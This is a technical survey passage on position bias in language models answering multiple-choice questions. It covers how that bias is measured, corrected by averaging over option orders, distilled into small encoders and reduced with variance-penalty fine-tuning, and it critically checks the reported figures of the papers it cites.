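### What the two factors measure in 41 models

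Ok and colleagues tested 41 checkpoints with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, but skew was only weakly correlated with accuracy (−0.33). More accurate models therefore change their answers less often, though the answers that change may still lean heavily towards one letter.

Arithmetic accounts for some of the link between flips and accuracy. A question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K orders, so the flip rate can't exceed K times the error rate. A model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 40% of them. On four-option tests, this limit has no effect when accuracy is 75% or lower, and the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

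The skew in the flipping answers followed the letter prior. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's prior on 5% of the questions and compared its direction with that of the skew on the rest. The median cosine similarity was 0.87 for four-option questions (1 means the same direction). It fell to −0.10 when they assigned the prior's values to the wrong letters.

They then compared PriDe with the method from *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which runs each question with its options in a given order and in reverse. The method multiplies the two probabilities for each option's content and chooses the option with the largest product. The table covers benchmarks with at least three options and reports changes in flip rate and skew as geometric means. The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across letters when every correct option is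 placed at the same letter. Rank reversals are the share of model pairs whose accuracy ranking depends on the order of the options.

| | No remedy | PriDe | Reversal | PriDe, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flip rate | – | 0% | −42% | −42% |
| Change in skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy gap between letters, in points | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Rank reversals | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
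| Change in accuracy, in points | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order, in points | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

PriDe and reversal narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts, but only reversal makes answers much more stable. Under PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. Dividing by the prior adjusts the letter probabilities within each order but does not force the answers to agree across orders.

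Reversing the order of the options removes some letter preferences but not others. With four options, the one at A moves to D and the one at B moves to C. Suppose the letters A to D add 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the log score. The two bonuses each option receives then add up to zero, so the preference disappears. If the model favours only A, with bonuses of 3, −1, −1 and −1, the totals are 2 for the options at A and D and −2 for those at B and C, so the outer options keep an advantage. On average, about half of a model's letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, survived reversal.

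The last row of the table shows why the flip rate alone can mislead. Reversal raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order also rose, by 6.2 points. The model settled on a wrong option for about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping. In nine out of ten of the new stable errors, this option had already been the model's most frequent choice across the orders. The position effect had sometimes hidden this mistaken preference by pushing the model to the right answer.

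A majority vote over a fixed set of option orders returns the same content however the question's options are initially ordered, so its flip rate is zero by construction, even if every answer is wrong. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy alongside the flip rate and the skew.

### What averaging over four orders gains

Permutation averaging is the most direct way to use several orders. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured its value in two small decoders, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. They presented each question in eight orders, using the four rotations of the original list and the four of the reversed list.

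| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer changed in at least one of eight orders | 77% | 55% |
| Accuracy with one order | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy with four orders averaged | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Disagreement between one original and one reversed order | 42% | 28% |
| Disagreement between the averages of the two cycles | 19% | 15% |

Averaging added 5.3 points to the smaller model's accuracy and 3.8 points to the larger model's, calculated from unrounded accuracies. It also made answers more stable, but averaging over the original cycle and over the reversed cycle still gave different answers on 19% of the questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. These differences can come from effects that a full cycle doesn't cancel, such as which options are next to each other.

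Averaging helped more when the model's weights were stored less precisely. Users often store weights in fewer bits to save memory, and Khan and colleagues simulated this by rounding them to 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fell to 35.1%, and averaging over four answer orders raised it to 47.8%. One question asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The rounded model answered A in all four rotations, but the average gave "flashlights and extra batteries" a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the next option.

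Averaging over orders multiplies the number of runs, so Khan and colleagues compared it with using the same computation for more precise weights. Running more orders was the better use of computation only when the weights already had at least 6 bits. Four runs with 6-bit weights read about 1.6 times as much weight data as one 16-bit run, and raised the smaller model's accuracy from 49.4% to 55.9%. A model can also be trained to reproduce such an average in a single run, as Liusie and colleagues did with small encoders.

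### Position bias in frontier models

Moving the correct answer changes accuracy much less in large models than in small ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, placing the correct option at A for every question in the first run, then at B, C and D in the other three. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the letters with the highest and lowest accuracy.

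| Model | Answering directly | Answering directly after five examples | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models generally have a smaller gap, but Qwen3-235B has a larger one than Qwen3-32B when both answer directly. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in every model here except GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended reasoning are almost immune to the bias. However, English results can be misleading, since GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese with step-by-step prompting.

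A small gap on an easy test is weak evidence that a model has no bias. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, with the options in every order. The bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Frontier models score above this range on standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that finding no signal there means the bias can't be measured, not that the models are unbiased. High accuracy also limits flips, so that at 97% accuracy, at most 12% of four-option questions can flip.

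Random variation also complicates measurement, because a commercial model can give different answers to the same prompt. Ok and colleagues therefore asked three OpenAI models the same 535 MMLU questions twice with the answer options in one order, as well as in all four rotations.

| Model | Flip rate over four orders | Disagreement, same order twice | Disagreement, two different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
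| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer significantly more often when the order changed than when the prompt stayed the same. These questions provide no clear evidence of an order effect in the other two models. A flip rate can greatly overstate the order effect if it isn't compared with how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

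Harder questions reveal more sensitivity to option order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) audited 18 models that accept both images and text. To test option order, it presented each question in six orders, using commonsense questions, visual maths problems and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The six closed models changed their answers on between 9% (ChatGPT 5.5) and 23% (ChatGPT 5.4-mini) of the questions. The smallest open model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, changed its answers on 79%.

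Paruchuri and colleagues also reordered documents, images and mixed material. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped on an average of 13.4% of questions across all five kinds of reordering. They repeated identical prompts only for two Gemini models, where reordering caused substantially more changes than repetition. The figures for the OpenAI and Anthropic models may include more random variation, since those services allowed less control over sampling.

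Hiding the question removes most of the evidence a model could use to choose an answer, which makes any preference for a slot easier to detect. Ovcharov did this on 8,128 questions from the judges' examination. GPT-5.6 chose A, B, C and D almost equally often (24%, 27%, 27% and 22%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose A only 8% of the time and D 42%. On a sample of 400 of these questions, Sonnet picked the correct option 12.2% of the time when it was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. With the question visible, Sonnet answered 74% of the same sample correctly, so ordinary accuracy largely hides this preference.

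Questions without a correct answer don't always produce a large skew. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight frontier models to choose among courses of action listed in random order. In the five-option scenarios, each slot received between 16.5% and 22.7% of the answers, compared with 20% for an even split. The most uneven result came from two-option scenarios about arms control, where Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65% of the time. These shares measure only the overall lean, so the order of the options may have changed individual answers more often than the shares suggest.

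Swapping the order of two items in a direct comparison can reverse a model's choice. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) describes a test in which models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B were nearly insensitive to order, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed their choice on nearly half of the decisive pairs when the attributes were swapped.

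Such reversals are harmless when a model uses position only to break a tie between options that seem equally good. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) distinguishes these cases from more serious ones, in which position overrides the model's real preference. *Tampered ML* (2026) provides evidence of the second kind. Models compared an original research design with a copy that contained a planted flaw, and often chose the original in only one of the two orders. In 92% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified the flaw in the order where it chose the original, yet it preferred the flawed design when the two swapped places.

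By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports no position bias in any of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges of paired responses. It did find the bias in every typed decision model it tested. These are specialised models for choosing among given options. Averaging their probabilities over both orders removes the bias by construction, but requires a second run.

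## Teaching a small encoder the average over all option orders

Permutation averaging is slow for long lists, even when it uses only the cyclic orderings. Liu and colleagues timed it on CLINC150 and found a median of 4.8 seconds per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for a single order.

In 2024, Liusie and colleagues proposed doing this computation during training instead. A large model, the teacher, answers each training question with its options in all K! orders. A small encoder, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's average probabilities from a single order. This is a form of knowledge distillation, which trains one model on another's output probabilities. The students were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors of BERT, with 110 or 330 million parameters, and the teachers had 7 and 11 billion.

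### The loss and its sampled form

For each content a, the target is the teacher's average probability:

P̄(a | x) = (1/K!) Σ_σ P(a | x, σ)

The student, with parameters θ, gives the probability p_θ(a | x, σ) after reading the options in one order σ. Its loss is

L(θ) = average over x and σ of KL[ P̄(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x, σ) ]

The target is the same for every order, so the loss reaches zero only if the student gives the same probabilities in every order. Suppose a teacher gives one of two options a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, so the target is their average, 0.6. A student that copies the teacher's two predictions has an average loss of 0.25, while one that predicts 0.6 in both orders has a loss of zero.

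The correct answers don't appear in this loss, so the method works on unlabelled questions, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. (Liusie and colleagues did use labels to choose the best checkpoint.)

Some commercial models return only text, without probabilities. The KL divergence still works in that case because it splits into two sums:

KL[P̄ ‖ p_θ] = −Σ_a P̄(a | x) ln p_θ(a | x, σ) + Σ_a P̄(a | x) ln P̄(a | x)

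The second sum doesn't involve the student, so training can ignore it. The first is the average of −ln p_θ over answers drawn from P̄. To draw one, show the teacher the question in a random order, let it sample an answer, and record the content it chose. With N such answers ã₁, …, ã_N, the loss becomes

L(θ) ≈ average over x and σ of −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p_θ(ãᵢ | x, σ)

This is the ordinary log loss, with the teacher's sampled answers as labels. The reverse divergence, KL[p_θ ‖ P̄], could not be estimated from samples in this way, because it contains the logarithm of the teacher's probability for every content. If a content never appeared in the samples, its estimated probability would be zero and the logarithm infinite.

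For harder tasks, Liusie and colleagues added an error-correction variant. The teacher answers the question with the options in a single order, and the student's input includes that answer after the options, as in "Prediction: A". The student is still trained to predict the average over all orders, so it learns when to correct the teacher's answer. At inference, each question takes one run of the large model and one of the encoder.

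### Sensitivity and positional bias

Liusie and colleagues measured order dependence in two ways. Permutation sensitivity compares the probabilities that a model gives to the same contents in two orders, and averages the difference over pairs of orders:

sensitivity(x) = average over σ, σ′ of D[ p(· | x, σ), p(· | x, σ′) ]

The distance D is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. KL divergence is unbounded, so a few extreme questions could have dominated the average. Total variation usually includes a factor of one half, but the published values seem to omit it. With that factor, sensitivity can't exceed 0.78 for four options, but Llama-2-7B, a decoder from Meta, has a sensitivity of 0.99 on the reasoning benchmark ReClor. Without the factor, a model that always answers A with certainty scores about 1.5.

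Positional bias looks at letters instead of contents. It averages each letter's probability over all orders and measures how far the result is from an even split:

bias(x) = D[ average over σ of p(slot | x, σ), uniform ]

A model with no sensitivity also has no positional bias, since each option appears at each letter equally often across all orders. But a model with no positional bias can still be sensitive. Suppose the options are "overpriced", "expensive" and "buying", and a model always chooses the option listed after "overpriced", or the first option if "overpriced" comes last. Over the six orders, it answers A, B and C twice each, so its positional bias is zero, but it chooses "expensive" in three orders and "buying" in the other three.

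Corrections such as PriDe, which use one weight per option letter for a whole dataset, mainly address positional bias. Liusie and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on Llama-2-7B with ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Positional bias fell from 0.24 to 0.05, but sensitivity fell only from 0.67 to 0.63, and accuracy stayed at 58.5%. Separate weights for each question lowered sensitivity to 0.40 and raised accuracy to 62.3%, close to the 64.3% from averaging over all orders. Finding those weights takes as many model runs as the full average, so the method is useful for diagnosis but doesn't save computation.

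Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the decision model they trained. They measured the gap between the model's average accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in every order tested. Dividing out an average preference for each slot widened this gap from 10.4 to 12.5 points. They concluded that its order effects were mostly specific to the question.

### Results on reading comprehension

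RACE++ consists of four-option English comprehension questions written for Chinese students from middle school to college. The teacher model was Llama-2-7B. The student model's figures are averages over four training runs.

| Model on RACE++ | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, one order | 61.2% | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B, average over 24 orders | 68.3% | 0 |
| DeBERTa-base, plain distillation | 26.9% | 0.05 |
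| DeBERTa-large, plain distillation | 47.9% | 0.11 |
| DeBERTa-base, error correction | 64.1% | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa-large, error correction | 68.1% | 0.25 |

With error correction, DeBERTa-large came within 0.2 points of the full average using one teacher run instead of 24. It did much more than copy the teacher's answer, since a single sampled answer is right only 58.4% of the time. Its predictions still depend on the option order, partly because reordering the options can change the content of the teacher's answer, and therefore the hint the student receives.

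Liusie and colleagues attribute the poor results of plain distillation to the small size of the students. Judging by their figures, unstable training is at least as likely a cause. The accuracy of DeBERTa-large had a standard deviation of 21.0 points across the four runs. Two runs at 26.9% and two at 68.9% would give the reported mean and standard deviation. If so, half the runs failed and the other half matched the averaged teacher without any hint. A lack of capacity alone would also not explain why BERT-base, an older and weaker encoder with 110 million parameters, reached 45.6% in every run to within a fraction of a point, while RoBERTa-large, three times its size, stayed at 26.9%.

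If half the runs did fail, the sensitivity of 0.11 is misleading too. If the failed runs had a sensitivity of 0.05, the same as DeBERTa-base, the successful runs would have had a sensitivity of about 0.17.

DeBERTa-base, whose accuracy was close to guessing, may not have given stable answers despite its sensitivity of 0.05. Suppose a student always gives A a probability of 0.28 and the other letters 0.24 each. Its sensitivity is only 0.06 because the probabilities hardly differ. But it always answers A, so the content it chooses changes with the option order on every question, and its flip rate over all orders is 100%. DeBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large both scored 26.9% with no measurable variation between runs, which is consistent with each always choosing a single letter.

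DeBERTa-large with error correction needed 30,000 training questions to match the averaged teacher, or 720,000 teacher runs at 24 option orders per question. The trained student saves 23 teacher runs per question compared with averaging, so it makes up for the runs used to produce its training data after about 31,000 questions. Each training run of the encoder took only about two hours.

With a text-only teacher, accuracy stopped improving at about 32 sampled answers per question. With only a few samples, the student was more accurate than a majority vote over the teacher's answers. Liusie and colleagues suggest that a student can infer the teacher's systematic preferences from many noisy examples, whereas a vote uses only the samples for one question.

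### Results on comparing summaries

SummEval contains 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. People rated the summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The model reads an article and two of its summaries and decides which is better on one of these qualities. The teacher was FlanT5-11B, a Google model fine-tuned on more than 1,600 language tasks. Two options have only two possible orders, so the full average takes two runs.

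| Accuracy on SummEval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-11B, one order | 61.6% | 70.5% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| FlanT5-11B, average over both orders | 68.9% | 79.7% | 61.4% | 67.0% |
| DeBERTa-large, plain distillation | 65.1% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| DeBERTa-large, error correction | 66.1% | 70.9% | 64.8% | 63.3% |

Plain distillation worked, and the teacher's hint added almost nothing. Sensitivity to option order fell from 0.38–0.44 in the teacher to 0.03 or 0.04 in the distilled student. About 2,000 examples were enough for coherence. The student also replaces the large model entirely, which error correction can't do.

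The DeBERTa-large student scored 3.5 points higher than the single-order teacher on coherence and 9.3 points higher on fluency, which supports Liusie and colleagues' description of the students as considerably better. Its gains of 1.0 point on consistency and 0.4 points on relevance are about as large as the variation between training runs. The student beat the averaged teacher only on fluency. All the test pairs come from 20 articles, so they overlap heavily and small differences are weak evidence.

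The teacher, FlanT5-11B, was fairly consistent on multiple-choice questions, with a sensitivity to option order of 0.10 on RACE++ and 0.14 on CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading. Its sensitivity rose to 0.42 when it judged the coherence of summaries, even though both tasks ask for the best item in a list whose order is irrelevant. Liusie and colleagues point out that FlanT5's fine-tuning included multiple-choice exams, and conclude that such training can teach a model to ignore order in tasks similar to those it was trained on, but not in general.

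The fine-tuning tasks can't be the whole explanation, however. The smaller FlanT5-3B, from the same family, had a sensitivity of only 0.12 to 0.20 on the four summary tasks and was more accurate than FlanT5-11B on all of them. The larger model's positional bias was almost equal to its sensitivity, so its preference was mostly constant. A single weight per label therefore helped much more than it had with Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge. It cut FlanT5-11B's sensitivity on coherence from 0.42 to 0.16 and raised its accuracy to 67.2%.

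The students could share their teacher's weakness. Liusie and colleagues trained and tested each student on the same dataset, so it is unknown whether a student that ignores option order in exam questions would also ignore it on other datasets.

### Later tests of the idea

Distillation does not always preserve robustness. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) studied language and image models that use misleading cues in their training data, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of bird. They applied several methods that reduce this reliance and then distilled the resulting models. The students were generally more susceptible to the cues than their teachers, and a larger teacher sometimes made this worse. Robustness transferred best between models of similar size, which is discouraging for distilling a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a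 330-million-parameter student. However, the teachers in the study were still somewhat biased, whereas an average over all option orders has no order effect.

Small encoders that read all the options together still depend on their order. *Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, 2026) trained six of them, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and tested each question in three random orders and in reverse. Reordering changed between 12% and 23% of the answers, but it changed none when an encoder scored each option separately.

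A model can also learn from its own predictions at its best position, rather than from an average over positions. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) applies this to long prompts in which one document among many contains the answer. The model's predictions with that document in a favourable position are the training target for less favourable positions. After this training, Llama-3-8B averaged 56.7% over 20 positions on the question-answering dataset WebQ, close to the 57.9% it reached at a favourable position.

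Distillation can also restore accuracy lost when a change of architecture removes most of the order effects. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, altered the position encoding and attention mask of three models that read images and text. Each altered model then learned from its unaltered version, which answered about 1,600 training questions in their original order only. The table gives averages over the three models and eight test settings, which included reordered images, examples and answer options.

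| | Average accuracy | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Altered, before distillation | 63.3% | 62.5% |
| Altered, after distillation | 66.2% | 65.6% |

The new architecture accounts for most of the gain in stability, and distillation accounts for the gain in accuracy. Running the teacher on one option order was enough because the student no longer had to learn order invariance from the target.

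In the most direct test of averaged targets, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026, *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*) trained language models to score several documents in one prompt. One method used labels averaged over ten shuffled teacher orders. Another used labels from a single teacher order and penalised differences between the student's own scores in two orders. The penalty gave more stable results than the averaged labels across 12 base models.

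The squared-error loss that they used suggests why. If a student gives a document the score s_σ in order σ, with mean s̄ over all orders, and the target is y, then

average over σ of (s_σ − y)² = (s̄ − y)² + Var_σ(s)

Averaging the teacher's outputs over ten orders instead of using one makes the target y more accurate, but the student's variance across orders keeps the same weight in this loss. An explicit penalty increases that weight. It also needs only one teacher run per example instead of ten, although reading each example in two orders roughly doubles the compute for a training step.

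## Penalising the variance of predictions across orders

Frohmann and colleagues penalised disagreement between orders while training their models on a teacher's labels. Guda and colleagues had already tried in 2025 to reduce disagreement without a teacher or correct answers, by fine-tuning language models on a measure of order sensitivity they call the Permutation Bias Metric (PBM).

### The metric on a three-option question

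The PBM is the variance penalty L_var from the discussion of training losses. It averages, over the contents, the variance of each content's probability across all K! orders. The probabilities cover only the option labels, so they sum to one. If a model answers the retail question with three options and its probabilities depend only on which option comes first, the six orders form three pairs, with identical predictions within each pair.

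| Option listed first | Probability of "overpriced" | Probability of "expensive" | Probability of "buying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| overpriced | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| expensive | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| buying | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The PBM is only 0.02, even though this model answers A in every order, whatever A contains. The largest possible value for K options is (K − 1)/K², which a model reaches if it always puts all its probability on the same slot. This maximum is 0.22 for three options, 0.19 for four and 0.11 for eight, so values for questions with different numbers of options are not directly comparable.

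The metric also depends on how confident a model is. On ARC-Challenge, the PBM was 0.009 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.027 for Qwen2.5-3B, yet reversing the options changed 52% of Llama's answers and only 20% of Qwen's. Llama probably gave the options more similar probabilities, so small shifts were enough to change its answer.

### Turning the metric into a loss

The PBM is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce it directly. The flip rate can't serve as a loss in this way, because it changes only when an answer flips. Guda and colleagues made two changes to the metric. They compared logarithms of probabilities, which they expected to give stronger gradients, and they added the entropy H of the predictions:

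Loss(x) = Σ_a Σ_σ [ln p(a | x, σ) − ln p̄(a | x)]² + λ Σ_σ H[p(· | x, σ)]

Here p̄ is the average probability over orders, and λ, the weight of the entropy term that discourages uniform guessing, was 0.1.

Taking logarithms changes which options contribute most to the loss. In the example, all three contents have the same variance, but "buying" contributes 4.4 times as much to the first sum as "overpriced" does, because its probability rises fourfold, from 0.1 to 0.4, while the probability of "overpriced" only doubles. The loss therefore gives the most weight to options with low probability, although these are often the least important for the model's final answer.

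Guda and colleagues did not update the whole model. They used low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and d columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r is the rank. With d = 12,288, as in GPT-3, a full update would change 151 million numbers per matrix, while a rank-1 adapter trains only 24,576. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model, and subtracting BA restores that model at any time. An operator can therefore attach the adapter for multiple-choice questions and remove it for everything else.

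Guda and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters on only the attention matrices. They drew 64 random training questions per epoch, so the five epochs on ARC-Challenge, which took 143 seconds, covered at most 320 questions. A rank-1 adapter probably has enough capacity for so little data, but the attention matrices may not be the best place for it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters on the attention matrices alone learned less than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of parameters.

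### Reusing the question

Computing the loss takes up to 24 runs per question, one for each order, but a decoder can share part of the work between them. The causal mask stops the question's tokens from attending to the options that follow, so the keys and values of the question's tokens are the same for every order. The model can compute and store them once, and process only the options for each order. Guda et al. (2025) had already proposed this caching for majority voting in *TINY*. An encoder can't use it, because its question tokens also attend to the options.

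For k orders, a question of q tokens and options totalling o tokens, caching reduces the number of tokens processed from k(q + o) to q + ko. With 24 orders, 60 question tokens and 40 option tokens, the number falls by 57.5%, from 2,400 to 1,020. In the experiments, the saving was between 36% and 55%.

The same cache reduces the computation needed at test time for permutation averaging, which Guda and colleagues call majority voting. Averaging raised accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, whose accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 55.2% to 45.5%. Averaging can lower accuracy, but a drop this large is surprising and could be a misprint. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for Phi-2's accuracy on QASC before any remedy, with 63.0% in the main results and 15.8% in the appendix.

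### Results on the training datasets

The experiments covered Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, all with about three billion parameters. Guda and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on four datasets:

- TeleQnA has questions about telecommunications, with two to five options.
- MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams and has four options.
- QASC consists of school science questions that require combining facts, with eight options.
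- ARC-Challenge has difficult school science questions with four options.

Averaged over the 12 combinations, the PBM fell by 58%, the share of answers that changed when the order was reversed fell by 52%, and the standard deviation of accuracy across orders fell by 27%. Accuracy in the original order rose by 20%. All these changes are relative.

The appendix contains two conflicting sets of results for the fine-tuned Phi-2. In one, PBM on ARC-Challenge fell from 0.0269 to 0.0214 and accuracy rose from 55.2% to 55.9%. In the other, PBM fell to 0.0148 and accuracy rose to 75.5%. The headline averages match only the second set, and recalculating them with the first gives a weaker result.

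| Average relative change | Headline | With the smaller Phi-2 gains |
|---|---|---|
| PBM | −58% | −45% |
| Answers changed on reversal | −52% | −26% |
| Spread of accuracy across orders | −27% | −21% |
| Accuracy | +20% | +7% |

Even the weaker averages depend heavily on a few cases. Reversing the order changed almost as many of Qwen's answers after fine-tuning as before on ARC-Challenge, and slightly more on TeleQnA and MedMCQA. The most impressive result is Llama's on QASC, where accuracy rose from 48.9% to 95.1% and the share of answers that changed on reversal fell from 65% to 13%. Averaging the original model's predictions over orders also raised accuracy there, to 83.7%, so the model could evidently already identify many of the right answers, but its slot preference had hidden this.

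One measure, the KL divergence between how often each letter is correct and how often the model chooses it, got worse, rising by 93% on average. Almost all of that rise comes from Qwen on MedMCQA, where the divergence went from a negligible 0.0006 to a still small 0.0082. The divergence fell in seven of the 12 combinations. Llama's increase on TeleQnA, from 0.09 to 0.31, is smaller in percentage terms but more serious.

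The comparison with PriDe, which divides out an average letter prior, also looks unreliable. Guda and colleagues report that PriDe raised Qwen's PBM on ARC-Challenge from 0.027 to 0.163, close to the four-option maximum. But Qwen with PriDe was right about 80% of the time, with little variation between orders, and a model like that can't have a PBM above about 0.12. Perhaps the calculation used scores that no longer summed to one after being divided by the prior.

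### Stable wrong answers

A loss that doesn't use labels can stabilise wrong answers as well as right ones, and Llama's results on MedMCQA suggest that this happened often. Its PBM fell from 0.0167 to 0.0000, and the share of its answers that changed when the order was reversed fell from 81% to 21%, but its accuracy also fell, from 37.0% to 32.1%.

These figures imply that before fine-tuning, the model gave the same answer in both orders, right or wrong, on at most 19% of questions. Afterwards it did so on 79%. It could have answered at most 32% of all questions correctly in both orders, so it gave the same wrong answer in both orders on at least 47%.

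The entropy term may also have been too weak. A PBM that rounds to zero means the probabilities typically changed by less than 0.01 between orders. If reversing the order still changed a fifth of the answers, the leading options must have been almost tied on those questions. Llama's predictions had apparently moved towards the uniform guessing that the term was meant to prevent.

### Transfer between datasets

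Guda and colleagues also tested each adapter on the datasets it was not trained on, and concluded that the method generally transfers well. According to their summary table, training Llama on TeleQnA reduced changes on reversal by 76% and raised accuracy by 28% on the other three datasets.

Those averages do not describe transfer. They exactly match the averages for adapters trained directly on each target dataset, so the summary apparently uses the wrong rows of the appendix. The transfer rows show the opposite result: predictions change 23% more often when the order is reversed, and accuracy is 32% lower. The summary rows for Qwen have the same error.

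The appendix lists 12 transfer tests for each model. The table counts how many of them improved on the original model.

| Model | PBM fell | Fewer changes on reversal | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Phi-2 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

For Llama, the PBM improved and accuracy fell every time. The worst case was the adapter trained on TeleQnA and tested on QASC. Its PBM fell from 0.0046 to 0.0012, but reversing the options changed 99% of the answers, up from 65%, and accuracy dropped from 48.9% to 13.7%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. The standard deviation of accuracy across the eight letters was 0.329. A model that always gives the same letter would have 0.331, so Llama was choosing one letter almost every time. Its PBM stayed low because it gave that letter only slightly more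 probability than the others.

Even the individual transfer results need caution, because some entries are probably copying errors. The Llama adapters trained on ARC-Challenge and on QASC have the same accuracy, PBM and reversal rate on TeleQnA, to four decimal places, and they also match each other on MedMCQA. Two separately trained adapters are unlikely to agree so closely.

### Consistency across examples and documents

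Similar losses can make a model less sensitive to the order of other material in its prompt. Users often include a few worked examples of a task before the actual question, and the order of these examples can change the answer. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, proposed InfoAC, which also trains a LoRA adapter without correct answers. Its consistency loss compares the final hidden vectors h_σ that a model produces for m different orders of the examples:

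L_con = Σ_σ [1 − cos(h_σ, h̄)]

Here h̄ is the average vector, and the loss is zero when all the vectors point in the same direction. A second loss compensates for the causal mask. It pulls each example's vectors towards those that a frozen copy of the model produces when the example comes last and can attend to all the others.

Xiang and colleagues tested ten examples in 20 random orders. Among questions that the majority vote over the orders got right, they measured the share that the model got wrong in at least one order. For a Llama model with seven billion parameters on a sentiment task, this share fell from 57% to 27% with the second loss alone and to 16% with both. The measure leaves out questions on which the majority was wrong, so it can't detect wrong answers that became more stable.

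Labels can prevent that outcome. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions with five retrieved documents, which have 120 possible orders. Their method groups the orders by the model's final hidden vector and generates one answer per group. If some answers are right and others wrong, training raises the probability of the most frequent right answer relative to the most frequent wrong one. If all the answers are wrong but the documents contain the right one, the model is trained to give it. Across three datasets, the share of Llama-3-8B's responses that contained the right answer rose from 45.7% to 52.3%. Generating an answer for all 120 orders when building the training data raised the share only slightly more, to 52.9%.

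### Training on the worst order

A different approach is to train on whichever order gives the highest loss:

L_worst = max_σ [−ln p(a* | x, σ)]

Suppose again that a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. Its shuffling loss, the average over both orders, is 0.655, and its worst-order loss is 1.204. Raising either probability lowers the average, but only raising the 0.3 lowers the worst-order loss. Neither loss ever falls because the model gets worse on its better order, but a variance penalty can, since lowering the 0.9 to 0.3 would reduce it to zero. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes a related problem in training on several datasets, where penalising the variance of the losses can make predictions equally bad on all of them.

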